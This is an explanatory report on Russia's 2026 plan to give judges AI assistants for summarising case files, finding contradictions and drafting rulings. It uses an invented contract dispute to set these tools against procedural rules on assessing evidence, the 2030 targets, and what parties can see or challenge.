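# Russia's plan for AI assistants to judges: summarising cases and analysing evidence

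## What did the head of Russia's Supreme Court announce?

Russia's Supreme Court is introducing AI assistants that prepare case material for judges, such as a summary of the file or a draft of a routine document, and leave the ruling to the judge. The assistants run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in answer to a request. The court's chairman, Igor Krasnov, approved the plan ("the Concept") on 3 September 2026. All courts are to have access to the AI services by the second quarter of 2027, and more than 95% of judges are to use them regularly by 2030, according to *Верховный суд утвердил концепцию внедрения ИИ в судопроизводство* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета.

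On 5 September, two days after signing the plan, Krasnov presented it in New Delhi at a forum of chief justices from BRICS and its partner countries. BRICS is a group of states named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and it has since grown. The Supreme Court of India, which hosted the forum, announced it for 4 to 6 September in *BRICS Chief Justices’ Forum in India* (2026).

### What he said

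The fullest direct quotation on what stays with judges is in *Краснов назвал ИИ инструментом в руках судьи, но не субъектом правосудия* (2026), a report by the state news agency RIA Novosti (РИА Новости). Krasnov said AI is "a tool in the judge's hands, a helper, but not a subject of justice", and still less a judge. He described deciding the case, assessing the evidence, establishing the truth and applying the law as acts of human judgement. He said this judgement rests on the law, conscience, impartiality and professional experience, among other things, "but not on probability".

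A shorter version of Krasnov's statement also circulated. Life.ru's *Нейросеть будет помогать выносить решения российским судам* (2026) reported the same afternoon, in paraphrase, that the assessment of evidence and the final verdict must stay with a human. That evening Тюлюбаева (2026), in *Судьям помогут нейросети* on the state broadcaster's news site Vesti, printed the same sentence as a quotation. It is probably condensed from the longer version, and it omits "applying the law", the item on Krasnov's list that the software comes closest to doing. Российская газета reported that judges in the pilot courts already use the software to check their rulings against the Supreme Court's interpretations of law.

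Krasnov said an "important task" of bringing neural networks into the courts is to achieve uniform court practice, remove logical contradictions, avoid judicial errors and make justice more predictable, according to РИА Новости's *Российские суды начали применять четыре разные модели ИИ, заявил Краснов* (2026). Uniform practice means that courts in different regions interpret the same law the same way. He added that feedback from judges shows demand for such tools, though neither RIA Novosti nor the legal news agency RAPSI, which published the most detailed account of the speech, reported a survey or figures to support this. He said another reason for modernising the courts was that technology also helps criminals, who can now harm thousands of people at once. RT на русском's *Краснов* (2026) quoted him calling for "technologically strong justice" in response.

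Reports of the speech contain little about the tasks. RIA Novosti and RAPSI quote Krasnov on purposes and limits, but not on summarising claims or the parties' positions. The news item from Верховный суд РФ (the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation) deals mostly with his proposals to the other BRICS courts and attaches the full speech. Other statements describe the tasks. Российская газета listed analysing case materials and checking the texts of rulings. In late October Denis Kunev, the judge who heads the Supreme Court's new AI centre, said that the software would point judges to contradictions in bulky case files, according to RAPSI's *Нейросети дадут подсказки истцам и укажут на противоречия документов* (2026). Summarising what the claimant wants and how the other side answers belongs with these tasks, because software has to work out what each account is before it can find a contradiction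 between them.

Krasnov's emphasis has shifted since September. In an October interview, he summed up his approach by saying that AI "should save the judge's time, not replace judicial discretion", and argued that automating routine work would leave judges more time for the evidence, according to *Краснов рассказал, как ИИ может помогать судьям* (2026) in the business daily Kommersant (Коммерсантъ). On 1 December he told the heads of regional courts much the same, adding that the final word always stays with the judge, РИА Новости reported in *Технологии ИИ призваны лишь экономить время судей, заявил Краснов* (2026).

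The programme aims both to save time and to make rulings more uniform. A transcription tool saves time without affecting the outcome of any case, but the assistants can make rulings more uniform only if some judges rule differently from how they would have ruled without them. The software must therefore have some influence on how judges apply the law. This does not by itself contradict the promise that humans decide, since a legal commentary or a colleague's note also influences a judge, who remains responsible for the ruling. But the promise does not specify how much influence the software may have.

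### What a language model does with a document

Krasnov's remark about probability is a fair description of the technology. When a user asks a language model to summarise a statement of claim, the software splits the request and the document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From this sequence, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software adds one of the likely tokens to the sequence and repeats the process until the summary is complete. Newer models often produce working notes before the answer, but they generate these in the same way. The probabilities depend partly on the document and partly on training, during which developers adjusted billions of numerical settings until the model predicted text well. Usually the document has enough influence to make the summary accurate. Sometimes the training has too much, and the model produces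 a sentence that would be true of most such cases but is false of this one, such as a payment deadline that the contract does not contain. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. The basic procedure does not compare the finished summary with the file, so developers have to add that check or the judge has to do it. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. If a file is longer than that, the software must summarise it in parts or select passages from it, and any detail it drops at this stage will be missing from the summary.

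### What was running and what was still a plan

In his speech, Krasnov said that some regions were piloting four large language models, which were still learning "intensively" from the Supreme Court's legal positions and from rulings that set the pattern for others (РАПСИ, *Краснов предложил создать рабочую группу БРИКС по вопросам ИИ в правосудии*, 2026). RIA Novosti went further in its headline, reporting that Russian courts were starting to use four AI models. So in September 2026 Russia had trials in some regions, an approved Concept and a new unit at the Supreme Court to carry it out.

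The larger part of Krasnov's announcement was a plan for an automated system called Digital Justice. It is to join all the existing court services, connect them to the state portal through which Russians deal with government offices, and bring AI into every stage of proceedings using Russian technology. He called this a "new ambitious task" and said that work on it was already actively under way. Nearly three months later, the courts had still not switched to the system. On 25 November, *Краснов анонсировал переход судов на платформу «Цифровое правосудие»* (2026), in the business newspaper Vedomosti, reported that they would do so "in the near future", replacing their present system, Pravosudie ("Justice").

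The Supreme Court itself was using five large language models by 1 December, according to РИА Новости, which did not say whether they include the four from the regional pilots. The court is also studying how it could safely use agentic AI systems, Коммерсантъ reported in October. These systems carry out a series of steps by themselves instead of answering one request at a time, so they would give a judge fewer chances to check the work.

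### Krasnov and the court he heads

Krasnov became chairman in September 2025, when the upper house of parliament appointed him after the death of his predecessor, Irina Podnosova. He made his career as an investigator, rose to deputy head of the Investigative Committee, which handles Russia's most serious criminal cases, and served as Prosecutor General from January 2020 until he moved to the court. Until a year before drawing the line between software and judicial judgement, he led the prosecutors who ask judges for convictions.

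His office matters because the Supreme Court sits above every other Russian court except the Constitutional Court, which rules on whether laws are constitutional. At the lowest level, justices of the peace hear small claims, minor offences and the least serious crimes. District courts hear appeals from the justices and most other civil and criminal cases. Above them are the regional courts and, since 2019, appeal and cassation courts that each cover several regions (a cassation court reviews whether the courts below applied the law correctly). Disputes between businesses go through a separate system of commercial courts, also under the Supreme Court. Russians call these *arbitrazh* courts, although they are state courts and have nothing to do with private arbitration.

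The Supreme Court hears final appeals and also guides lower courts on how to apply the law. A federal constitutional law governs its powers and work (Supreme Court of the Russian Federation, 2014), and Article 126 of the Constitution lets it issue explanations on questions of court practice. It often does so through its Plenum, the assembly of the court's judges, which adopts resolutions on how lower courts should read a statute. The court also publishes reviews of cases with its comments. Russia has no general doctrine of binding precedent like England's, but in practice lower courts follow these texts, and a judge who departs from them can expect a higher court to overturn the ruling.

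These texts are the "legal positions" on which the four models are training. The Supreme Court, which interprets the law for lower courts, is therefore also choosing the models' training material. Krasnov told Коммерсантъ that AI could also help find regional differences in how courts rule, and questions on which the Supreme Court should issue further explanations.

### The workload behind the plan

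The practical argument for the assistants starts with the workload of the lowest courts. Justices of the peace decided more than 27 million cases in a year, and the average justice hears 490 a month, according to Российская газета. The newspaper also said that some regions had developed "assembly-line justice", in which deadlines and performance figures take priority over the substance of a case, and that this needed correcting. The article, which draws on a St Petersburg newspaper, does not attribute the figures or the complaint to anyone, and it does not give the year for the 27 million cases.

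That total is plausible. All Russian courts together decided more than 34 million cases in 2025, according to Верховный суд РФ's *Доклад Председателя Верховного Суда на итоговом совещании за 2025 год* (2026), the chairman's annual report. If both figures are for the same year, justices of the peace handled roughly four in five cases.

The average of 490 cases a month is harder to accept. A justice with that load would handle 5,880 cases a year, so 27 million cases would require about 4,600 justices. Russia has more than 7,000 such posts, and if all were filled, each justice would handle at most about 320 cases a month. Vacancies and long absences could explain part of the gap, since the remaining justices take over their colleagues' cases. The higher figure may also include applications that justices deal with after a ruling, or come from busier regions. Without a source for the figure, there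 is no way to choose between these explanations, and 490 is better read as the load of a busy justice than as a national average.

Even 320 cases a month is a heavy load. In 21 eight-hour working days, it leaves a justice about half an hour per case, including hearings, reading and writing, and 490 cases leave about 20 minutes. Justices can handle this many because many of the cases are court orders. A utility company or a bank applies for an undisputed debt, the justice checks the papers and issues the order without a hearing, and the debtor can cancel it by objecting in time. Such an order may take a few minutes, which leaves the rest of the time for contested cases.

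The workload figures support the case for some of the assistants more than others. An application for a court order is short and follows a standard form, so summarising it would save almost no time, though a tool that fills in the order might save a good deal. Summaries and searches for contradictions are most useful in long files with many documents, which are more typical of district and commercial courts than of the justices whose 27 million cases make the problem look so large. Faster work alone would also not stop judges from rushing through cases. Krasnov expects judges to spend the time they save on evidence, and they may, but a justice who works to deadlines and performance figures could just as easily spend it on the next case.

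## What would the assistants do at each stage of a case?

The Concept covers a case from the first filing to enforcement of the ruling and review by higher courts, according to *Через три года готовить судебные акты в российских судах будет ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews. The plan is based on an order from the chairman, as the Supreme Court (Верховный суд РФ) noted in October. Such an order is not a law, so the procedural codes still determine what a judge has to do at each stage, and the software has to work within those rules.

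The court published the Concept on its website. In *Более 95% судей в России будут использовать ИИ как инструмент для работы*, written for Vesti, Ананьева (2026) quoted the Concept's description of AI as "a tool to help the judge, not a replacement", which matches Krasnov's speech. She reported that the courts will introduce the services in stages and favour Russian technology. Kunev, whose centre is responsible for the work, used to run the information and analysis department at the Prosecutor General's Office, where Krasnov previously worked. CNews noted that the plan's budget was unspecified.

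Life.ru's *ИИ для 95% судей* (2026) lists the risks named in the Concept as hallucinated laws and rulings, leaks of personal data, cyberattacks, dependence on foreign technology, a possible loss of judicial independence, and resistance from judges. In response, the court requires that people check what the software produces, and that the systems be Russian and run on a closed network. The Concept does not provide for using public AI services on court work. A closed network is a sensible way to prevent leaks, and using Russian technology is a sensible way to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The only listed safeguard relevant to the loss of independence is human checking, which is done by the same judge whose independence is at risk.

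An invented dispute shows what each tool would do. A contractor renovates a warehouse for 2,000,000 roubles. The customer must pay within 14 days of completion or owe a penalty of 0.1% of the price, or 2,000 roubles, for each day of delay. The customer pays on 14 August. The completion certificate gives 1 June as the completion date, but a letter from the customer's engineer gives 11 June. If the certificate is right, payment was due on 15 June and came 60 days late, so the penalty is 120,000 roubles. If the engineer is right, payment was due on 25 June and came 50 days late, so the penalty is 100,000 roubles. The contractor sues for 120,000.

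### Filing the claim

The first tool is for the claimant. As the contractor's lawyer uploads the claim and its attachments, the software compares them with the legal requirements and shows prompts in real time, so that the lawyer can correct the papers before the court receives them. Kunev told the Kazan Digital Week conference that in a claim for money, such as this one, the service could point out that there is no proof of a pre-claim letter, according to RAPSI. (A business normally has to send this written demand before it sues another.) The service could also check the calculation of the court fee and suggest that the claimant look again at the choice of court. The fee rises with the sum claimed, so to check it the software first has to find the figure of 120,000 in the claim.

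Kunev said the prompts should keep people's claims from being refused or returned on formal grounds. The lawyer has to check each prompt, and the judge still decides whether to accept the claim. A prompt for an unnecessary document wastes a few minutes, but a missing prompt can do more harm because the lawyer may assume the file is complete. Life.ru reported that courts would also use software to sort incoming cases by category and organise their documents.

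The plans also include AI that will help citizens write their claims and estimate their prospects, according to Российская газета. Estimating prospects goes much further than reminding them about a missing letter. If the contractor learns before filing that courts usually prefer the later date in such disputes, he may claim only 100,000 roubles, and no judge will consider the other 20,000. Judges cannot check this kind of output, because it affects which claims reach them.

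### Recording the hearing

A commercial court would normally decide a claim this small from written documents alone. But suppose the judge calls a hearing to question the contractor's site manager about the dates. The software transcribes the audio and arranges the text as a draft of the official record. Kunev said this work now takes hours and will take minutes, and that 21 regions are already piloting the system.

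The secretary has to compare the draft with the recording. The secretary and the judge then sign the record, and the parties can object to mistakes in it. The most serious errors can be very small. In Russian, *my zakonchili* means "we finished" and *my ne zakonchili* means "we did not finish". If the software misses the *ne* when the site manager talks about 1 June, the record supports the wrong side, and the sentence looks normal to anyone who reads it without listening to the recording. Any tool that later uses the record will repeat the error.

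This also limits the time saved. A secretary who checks the draft by replaying a whole two-hour hearing needs two hours, however quickly the software produced the draft. The work can fall from hours to minutes only if the secretary checks selected passages, such as dates, sums and negations, and trusts the rest.

### Summarising the arguments

The court plans a separate tool for long files, in which a judge cannot quickly reconstruct the order of events or compare the parties' positions. The tool would take in the claim, the response, the contract, the letters and the hearing record. It would produce a short summary of the claim, an account of each side's position and a chronology, according to Агентство политических новостей's *В РФ искусственный интеллект почти полностью возьмёт на себя анализ доказательств в материалах судебных дел* (2026), which retells an article in Коммерсантъ.

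In the contractor's case, a two-sentence summary would cover the arguments. The contractor seeks 120,000 roubles for 60 days of delay and relies on the certificate. The customer admits 50 days and relies on the engineer's letter. A judge who reads this summary knows what the dispute is about and which two documents to open first.

The chronology is harder to get right because it has to include completion. An entry reading "1 June: work completed" presents the contractor's version as if it were undisputed background. Separate entries for the date on the certificate and the date in the letter leave the question open. A developer could reasonably build either kind of chronology, but only the second is safe for a judge who has to stay neutral until the end of the case, because it records what each document contains without presenting either date as fact.

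The judge has to check the summary against the file. Kunev said the tool would have to cite documents and passages, though in RAPSI's wording this duty clearly covers the contradictions and only possibly the summary. Citations would make each sentence in the summary easy to check, but they would not help the judge find an argument that the software left out. The parties would notice such a gap fastest, since they know what they argued, but neither Kunev nor the press accounts of the Concept mention showing them the summary.

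### Finding contradictions

Kunev said that if two documents give different dates for the performance of an obligation, the system will point out the contradiction to the judge. His example is almost the same as the one in the contractor's file.

Such a search could work by extracting factual statements from every document (who did what, when and for how much), grouping those about the same event, and comparing them. For the contractor's file, the software would produce a short note that the certificate gives 1 June as the completion date and the engineer's letter gives 11 June, with a link to each passage. It could add that ten days at 2,000 roubles a day come to 20,000 roubles, a sixth of the claim. A program can do this kind of evidence analysis without taking either side.

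The judge then decides which date counts. Kunev said that only the judge determines what a discrepancy means for the dispute, while examining and assessing the evidence (a task that Russian law defines separately). He said the tool is useful because it brings an important detail to the judge's attention in time.

The judge has to consider why the two dates differ. The parties may have signed the certificate early to meet a budget deadline, or the engineer may have written from memory and got the date wrong. Both dates may even be correct, if the main work ended on 1 June and the contractor spent ten more days repairing defects. The judge then has to work out from the contract which of the two events counts as completion.

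A list of contradictions also leaves out some problems with the evidence. Different dates are easy to find because two documents disagree. But if the person who signed the certificate had no authority to sign it, there may be no second document to compare it with, and the search will find nothing. A judge who treats the list as complete will miss that problem.

The court wants the tool to analyse evidence and find contradictions with more than 90% accuracy by 2030, according to *Более 95% судей в России начнут использовать ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. This target concerns how often the tool is right, not how much of the work it does, so it does not support the report by Агентство политических новостей that AI would take over evidence analysis "almost entirely".

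Accuracy can mislead even as a measure of quality. Suppose the software compares 1,000 pairs of statements, and ten of the pairs really contradict each other. A tool that never flags anything is right about the other 990, so it is 99% accurate but useless. A second tool finds nine of the ten contradictions but also raises 21 false alarms. It makes 22 mistakes, so its accuracy is only 97.8%. Recall and precision describe this tool better. Its recall, the share of real contradictions that it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 30%, so the judge has to look at 30 flags to find nine real problems. A target of 90% recall would therefore be much more demanding than a target of 90% accuracy, which a tool that flags nothing could meet.

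### Searching for the law

Once the facts are clear, the judge needs the rules on penalties. The software takes the details of the case and returns the relevant legislation, the Supreme Court's explanations, and rulings in similar cases. In criminal cases it would also provide information on sentencing, which Kunev called an opinion, not an instruction.

Krasnov told Коммерсантъ, according to Vesti, that when AI proposes a legal position and cites court practice for it, the judge must find any errors and independently assess whether the recommendation is well founded. He also said that future judges must be able to disagree with AI professionally and give reasons.

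A judge can quickly check that a cited law exists, and the court plans safeguards against invented sources. Checking that the law applies takes more thought. For example, Article 333 of the Civil Code lets a court reduce a penalty that is clearly out of proportion to the harm. A penalty of 0.1% a day amounts to 36.5% a year, so a good search would probably return this article. But when the debtor is a business, the court may reduce the penalty only if the debtor asks it to. If the customer never asked, the court can't use the article to reduce the penalty, even if the assistant quotes it correctly. The judge has to read the customer's response itself to see whether it makes that request.

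### Drafting the ruling and checking its logic

Kunev said the Concept provides for AI drafts of whole rulings and of individual passages. A Russian ruling opens with the names of the court and the parties, sets out what each side argued, gives the court's reasons, and ends with the decision. The opening and the arguments can come almost directly from the case file and the summary.

The reasons require a completion date. The software can leave it blank, write one version for each date, or choose a date. If it chooses, the judge receives a finished argument for one side, perhaps before deciding anything. It is unclear from Kunev's reported remarks which of these the system will do, and the promise that humans assess the evidence depends largely on this. It would be safest for the judge to enter the date and the reason for choosing it before the software writes the text.

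Kunev did set a standard for checking. The judge has to review the substance of every draft, confirming each fact against the case file and making sure each legal reference is genuine and applicable. In the contractor's case, the judge would check the 14 days and the 0.1% against the contract, 14 August against the bank record, and read both documents about completion. This would take minutes in a file with five documents, but doing it properly in a file with 5,000 pages would use up much of the time the draft had saved.

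Another tool checks the logic of a finished draft and corrects technical errors. If the judge accepts 11 June in the reasons but still awards 120,000 roubles, the software should flag the mismatch, since 50 days at 2,000 roubles come to 100,000. According to Агентство политических новостей, the software would also compare the draft with the legal positions of the Supreme Court, which judges in the pilot courts already do. The judge has to decide whether each warning is justified. These checks cannot show whether the judge chose the right date, because a ruling based on 1 June that awards 120,000 roubles would also be consistent.

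### After the ruling

If the contractor wins and the customer does not pay, the contractor needs a writ of execution, the document that lets bailiffs or a bank collect the money. District courts were already issuing more than half of their writs electronically in the first half of 2026, Российская газета reported, citing the Judicial Department, which administers the courts.

The court also wants to use AI to study many cases together. Kunev said AI could summarise court practice, find recurring errors and group the reasons why higher courts change or overturn rulings. If dozens of appeals depended on whether a certificate or a letter proves completion, the Supreme Court could settle the question in an explanation or add it to judges' training.

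He added that the court would analyse trends and not assess a particular judge's work by a single indicator. This does not rule out assessing a judge by several indicators. Kunev also said, according to RAPSI's second report on his talk, that the system will record every user's interaction with it for later checks. He presented the log as protection against cyberattacks, but it could also show how often each judge departs from the software's suggestions.

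### The targets and how to measure them

Парламентская газета published the most complete list of targets for 2030. The table adds a way to measure each target and the date by which all courts are to have access, which comes from Российская газета.

| Target | What the court could count |
|---|---|
| All courts have access by the second quarter of 2027 | Courts where judges can use each service, counted separately |
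| More than 95% of judges use AI services regularly | Judges who use each service in most working weeks |
| AI prepares more than 90% of hearing records | Records that began as an AI draft, as a share of all records |
| AI generates 30–50% of draft procedural documents | AI drafts as a share of all drafts, for each type of document |
| Judges approve at least 80% of drafts without major edits | Differences between the draft and the signed text |
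| Evidence analysis is more than 90% accurate | Recall and precision on files in which lawyers have already marked the contradictions |
| Simple cases take 20–30% less time | Median days from filing to ruling, for the same type of case |
| Complaints and reversals fall by 15–20% | Appeals and changed or overturned rulings per 1,000 rulings |

The date for giving all courts access is the nearest, and it may already be slipping. In late October, Krasnov said this would happen in the "medium term", which is vaguer than the second quarter of 2027, and that more than 20 regions were piloting the system, according to Vedomosti. On 1 December, the Supreme Court showed its tools for working with case files and searching its legal positions at AI Journey, a conference organised by the state-controlled bank Sber. The court's press service called them prototypes, RAPSI reported. That left four to seven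 months to turn them into services for the whole country. Speech recognition could plausibly be ready by then, but the file tools look much less certain, so it would help to count each service separately.

The 95% target may be the easiest to reach, though it sounds the most ambitious. A judge whose hearings the software transcribes is already a regular user, so if AI prepares more than 90% of hearing records, most judges who hold hearings will meet the definition even if they never open a summary or a draft. Press accounts of the target also differ. РБК's *В Прикамье оценили внедрение искусственного интеллекта в судопроизводство* (2026), an article in the Perm edition of a business news outlet, described it as providing 95% of judges with the services, which is easier still.

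Whether the courts meet the target for drafts depends on which documents they count. Suppose the judge in the contractor's case issues an order accepting the claim, an order setting the hearing date and the final ruling. If AI drafts only the two orders, it has produced two thirds of the drafts in the case and no part of the ruling. The courts could therefore exceed 50% with routine paperwork alone.

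If the courts meet both drafting targets, with AI generating 30–50% of all drafts and judges approving 80% of those without major edits, then software will write 24–40% of the courts' procedural documents and judges will leave them largely unchanged. This is harmless for orders that set a hearing date, but for rulings it would matter a great deal whether the judge agreed with the text or just did not read it closely. The approval rate doesn't show which, since a judge who signed every draft unread would score 100%. The court could find out more by asking a second judge to check a sample of approved drafts against the files.

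A cut of 20–30% would shorten a simple 60-day case to 42–48 days. (Коммерсантъ rounded the target up to a third in its summary line.) Part of those 60 days is time the law gives the parties to reply, which software cannot shorten, so the whole saving has to come from the rest. Because the tools will be introduced in stages, the court can compare how case times change in regions that have them and regions that don't. This helps to separate the effect of the software from that of a new law or fewer claims. The comparison will no longer be possible once every court has access, so the court needs to collect the figures before then.

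The last target is the hardest to interpret. If parties now appeal against 100 of every 1,000 rulings and higher courts change or overturn 20, meeting the target would reduce appeals to between 80 and 85 and changed or overturned rulings to 16 or 17. Better rulings could produce that result, but so could both courts relying on the same AI output, because the Concept also extends AI to higher courts' review of rulings. If the judge in the contractor's case and the judge on appeal both rely on a chronology that puts completion on 1 June, they will probably agree even if the date is wrong. Fewer reversals would be stronger evidence of better rulings if judges who had not used the software reviewed a sample of the same cases from the original documents.

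## Where does Russian law separate analysing evidence from assessing it?

Ananyeva wrote on Vesti that neural networks would analyse evidence in Russian courts, and Krasnov told the BRICS forum that assessing evidence is an act of human judgement. Both statements can be true, because Russia's procedural codes define assessment as a step, with rules on who does it and how, while "analysis" is an everyday word with no defined legal meaning.

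The codes call much of what the software would do "checking" evidence. The Criminal Procedure Code regulates in detail how officials collect, record, check and assess evidence, as Balakshin (2015) notes in *Принцип свободы оценки доказательств в системе принципов российского уголовного судопроизводства*. Under Article 87, checking an item means comparing it with the rest of the evidence, establishing where it came from, and obtaining more evidence that supports or refutes it. A program that finds two different completion dates for the same warehouse is comparing evidence. The code assigns checking to the investigator, the prosecutor and the court, but it does not stop them from using a tool, just as a judge may search a PDF for a name.

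Russian law distinguishes checking evidence from assessing it, but the difference is small. *Требования к доказательствам*, a teaching sheet for students at Novosibirsk State Technical University, says that they establish whether evidence is reliable by comparing it with other evidence and finding where the two agree and differ. Most of the work is in this comparison, and the judge then has to decide what it means.

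### The rules on assessment

Civil and commercial courts follow almost identical rules, in Article 67 of the Civil Procedure Code and Article 71 of the Commercial Procedure Code. The court assesses evidence by its own inner conviction, which must rest on a comprehensive, full, objective and direct examination of the evidence in the case. No item has a predetermined weight. The judge considers whether each item is relevant, admissible and reliable, and then whether all the evidence together is sufficient. Criminal courts follow the same approach under Articles 17 and 88 of the Criminal Procedure Code, and under Article 17 judges must also be guided by the law and their conscience. The rules date from the codes' adoption in 2001 and 2002, and neither Krasnov nor Kunev has announced a change to them as part of the AI programme.

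In the warehouse dispute, the certificate and the engineer's letter are both relevant because each gives a completion date. Both are admissible unless the law requires another form of proof. The dispute is about their reliability. Under Article 71, a document is reliable if the court checks it and finds that its contents correspond to reality.

Judges assess evidence by "inner conviction", but their rulings must explain why the court accepted some evidence, rejected other evidence and preferred one item to another. Vilkova (2015), in *Свобода оценки доказательств в уголовном судопроизводстве*, describes two sides of the freedom to assess evidence. Nobody outside may interfere in the assessment, and the person assessing is inwardly free within requirements meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. A software warning is probably not interference if the judge can ignore it without consequences,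 but it would be much closer to interference if ignoring it counted against the judge.

Influencing a judge's inner conviction is not in itself unlawful. Azarova (2023) argues in *The Impact of the Court's Inner Conviction on the Evaluation of Evidence* that this conviction directly affects how a criminal court evaluates evidence. In *Влияние участников процесса на внутреннее убеждение судьи*, an article on how trial participants influence the judge's conviction, the Omsk lawyer Galushko (2025) describes its formation as a many-sided cognitive process. Litigants try to influence it at every hearing, but they do so in front of each other and can respond, whereas an AI summary may reach only the judge.

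The ban on fixed weights is a reaction to older Russian law. Before the judicial reform of 1864, a confession counted as the best possible proof, and a nobleman's testimony outweighed a commoner's. A program that scored documents for reliability could bring back something similar. If it gave every signed certificate 0.9 and every letter 0.6, a certificate would outweigh a letter before the judge had read either. RAPSI quoted Kunev making a related point about sentencing statistics, that how often courts impose a punishment does not justify imposing it on a particular person.

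Balakshin doubts that free assessment of evidence is a principle, and would replace it with a set of specific principles in a single article. His proposal does not concern AI, but more specific rules would be easier to apply to software than "inner conviction".

Judges must also examine the evidence directly. Article 157 of the Civil Procedure Code requires them to hear the parties and witnesses, read the written evidence and inspect the physical evidence. Article 240 of the Criminal Procedure Code imposes a similar duty, except in special procedures such as the one for defendants who accept the charge. A ruling may rest only on evidence that the court examined in this way. A judge can therefore use a summary to find the right document, but must still read it.

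The assistants threaten this rule most, because they are partly meant to spare judges some reading. A judge who reads the summary of a 5,000-page file and opens only the passages it cites has directly examined only those passages. The hearing record is unlikely to show this, because it lists the documents that the court went through, not how closely the judge read them. Judges could already break the rule by skimming files without AI, but a good summary makes the breach more tempting and harder to notice.

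### Four tasks on the border

Deciding what to leave out of a summary is a judgement of relevance. Dropping a repeated address is harmless, but dropping the engineer's letter would remove half the dispute. When a judge refuses to admit a document as irrelevant, the parties find out and can object, but nobody tells them what a summary has left out. The letter is still evidence in law, because it is in the file and the judge has to read it, so the omission does harm only if the judge reads just the summary. A list of every document the summary does not mention would make that less likely.

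Ranking contradictions by importance goes further, because importance depends on what each side has to prove. Under Article 65 of the Commercial Procedure Code, the court determines this from the parties' claims and objections. Even putting the two completion dates above a misspelt company name involves a judgement of relevance, though nobody would object to it. But a program that ranked contradictions by the money at stake would put the dates, worth 20,000 roubles, above a conflict over whether the contractor ever sent the pre-claim letter. That conflict has no sum attached, yet it could stop the court from considering the claim at all. Listing contradictions in page order, or letting the judge choose how to sort them, avoids this problem.

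Pointing out an inconsistency in a witness's evidence can mean describing the evidence or assessing it. If the site manager said 1 June in court and 11 June in an email, a program can put the two statements side by side without judging either. Calling them inconsistent is correct only if both refer to the same event, and he may have meant the main work in one and the repairs in the other. Calling the site manager himself inconsistent already assesses his reliability.

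In criminal trials the label can also have procedural effects. Under Article 281 of the Criminal Procedure Code, if a witness's earlier testimony differs substantially from their testimony in court, the court may read out the earlier testimony at a party's request. This can bring a statement made to investigators into the trial. A label that only the judge sees fits this rule badly, because a party has to make the request.

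Consistency also doesn't prove that evidence is reliable, because a competent forger makes the documents agree. According to the Supreme Court, Krasnov warned in October that criminals use the new technologies to falsify digital evidence.

Drafting the findings of fact involves assessing the relevance, reliability and sufficiency of the evidence together. For example, "The contractor completed the work on 1 June, as the certificate confirms" is an assessment of evidence, whether a judge or an AI assistant writes it. If the judge has not already decided the date, the draft contains an assessment that the judge has not made.

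The best argument for allowing even this is that human assistants already do it. Under Article 58 of the Commercial Procedure Code, a judge's assistant may help to prepare draft rulings but may not administer justice. Having an assistant type a ruling does not make it invalid. But software is not fully comparable to a human assistant. A party can ask for the removal of a human assistant who has an interest in the case, and the judge can ask the assistant why the draft gives more weight to the certificate. A language model can also generate an answer to that question, but the answer is new text that may not reflect how the model produced the draft.

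In Resolution No. 55 of 2016, on criminal verdicts, the Plenum of the Supreme Court told judges not to copy testimony and other evidence from the indictment into the verdict without regard to what happened at the trial. Copying the prosecution's ready-made text was easier than writing a new one. An AI draft creates the same temptation, and a judge may be less suspicious of it because it comes from the court's own system.

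### What the rules had settled by late 2026

According to RAPSI, Kunev said that the rule reserving the decision for the judge cannot be interpreted broadly. Applying the rule to a summary or a ranked list still requires some interpretation, and as of early December no published statute or court rule was known to provide it.

Parliament passed a general law on AI in 2026. The Federation Council, its upper house, approved the law on 17 July, and Vesti described it as a measure to support the development of AI. The Supreme Court has relied on orders from its chairman for its own use of AI. Nekrasova (2026), in *Правосудие в один клик*, an article for the legal publisher Garant, identifies the Concept as Order No. 59-P and calls it a general document. On 13 November Krasnov signed Order No. 73-P, which approves a wider plan for the digital transformation of the courts up to 2030. It refers back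 to the Concept for the scope and manner of using AI.

An order like this can specify which software courts use, and could even require them to show summaries to the parties. But only a federal law can add a ground of appeal to a procedural code, and little time remains to pass one. According to CNews, the court plans to pilot the AI services in the first quarter of 2027, just before every court is due to get access.

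Existing law does little to separate analysing evidence from assessing it. Article 16 of the Personal Data Law bans organisations, with some exceptions, from making decisions that have legal consequences for a person solely by automated processing of personal data. A ruling probably falls outside that ban once a judge signs it, even if the judge changed nothing in the draft.

The judges' Code of Ethics, which the All-Russian Congress of Judges adopted in 2012, sets general duties of independence, impartiality and conscientiousness. A judge who signs drafts without reading them arguably breaches these duties, but the duties do not separate permitted AI tasks from forbidden ones. Neither Krasnov nor Kunev has cited a specific ethics rule on AI. Ukraine's judges do have such a rule, which permits AI only where its use does not concern assessing evidence or making decisions (Bernaziuk, 2026,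 *Штучний інтелект у правосудді*).

### What a party can find out and challenge

A party has no clear right to learn that the judge used AI. The codes' rules on notifying parties predate the assistants, and Krasnov and Kunev have not publicly promised that parties will be told.

Whether a party may see the AI's output depends largely on where the court keeps it. Parties can read and copy the case file, but a judge's private notes are not part of that file, and a court could treat an AI summary like those notes. Order No. 73-P makes the question more pressing because it puts a "digital court case" at the centre of the new system. The parties have a good argument for reading a summary stored in that digital case with the contract, but a much weaker one if it is stored in a separate workspace for the judge.

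The transcription tool is the exception, because the parties can object to mistakes in the hearing record. In civil cases, they have five days after the record is signed to do so.

The planned log of each user's interactions with the system would be the best evidence of how a judge used the software, but RAPSI's reports on Kunev's talk do not mention access for the parties. Opening the log would also create a problem, because judges deliberate in secret and a breach of that secrecy leads to automatic reversal. If a judge, while deliberating, asks the assistant for one draft that uses 1 June and another that uses 11 June, the log will contain a trace of the judge's hesitation. If Supreme Court staff can read it, a party could argue that the log breaches secrecy. The court could limit the risk by sealing these entries, but then nobody could use them to check whether the judge relied too heavily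 on the software.

An appeal based only on the judge's use of AI would probably fail. In civil cases, a procedural violation normally leads to reversal only if it led, or could have led, to a wrong ruling. A higher court may not overturn a correct ruling for purely formal reasons.

A few violations always lead to reversal. RAPSI reported on 1 December that the Supreme Court had recently overturned a ruling because a judge who had not heard the case had signed it. It seems unlikely that a court would extend this rule to rulings written by software on the argument that they also lack a proper author. The rule concerns which judge signs, and here the right judge has signed. The Supreme Court is also promoting AI drafts itself.

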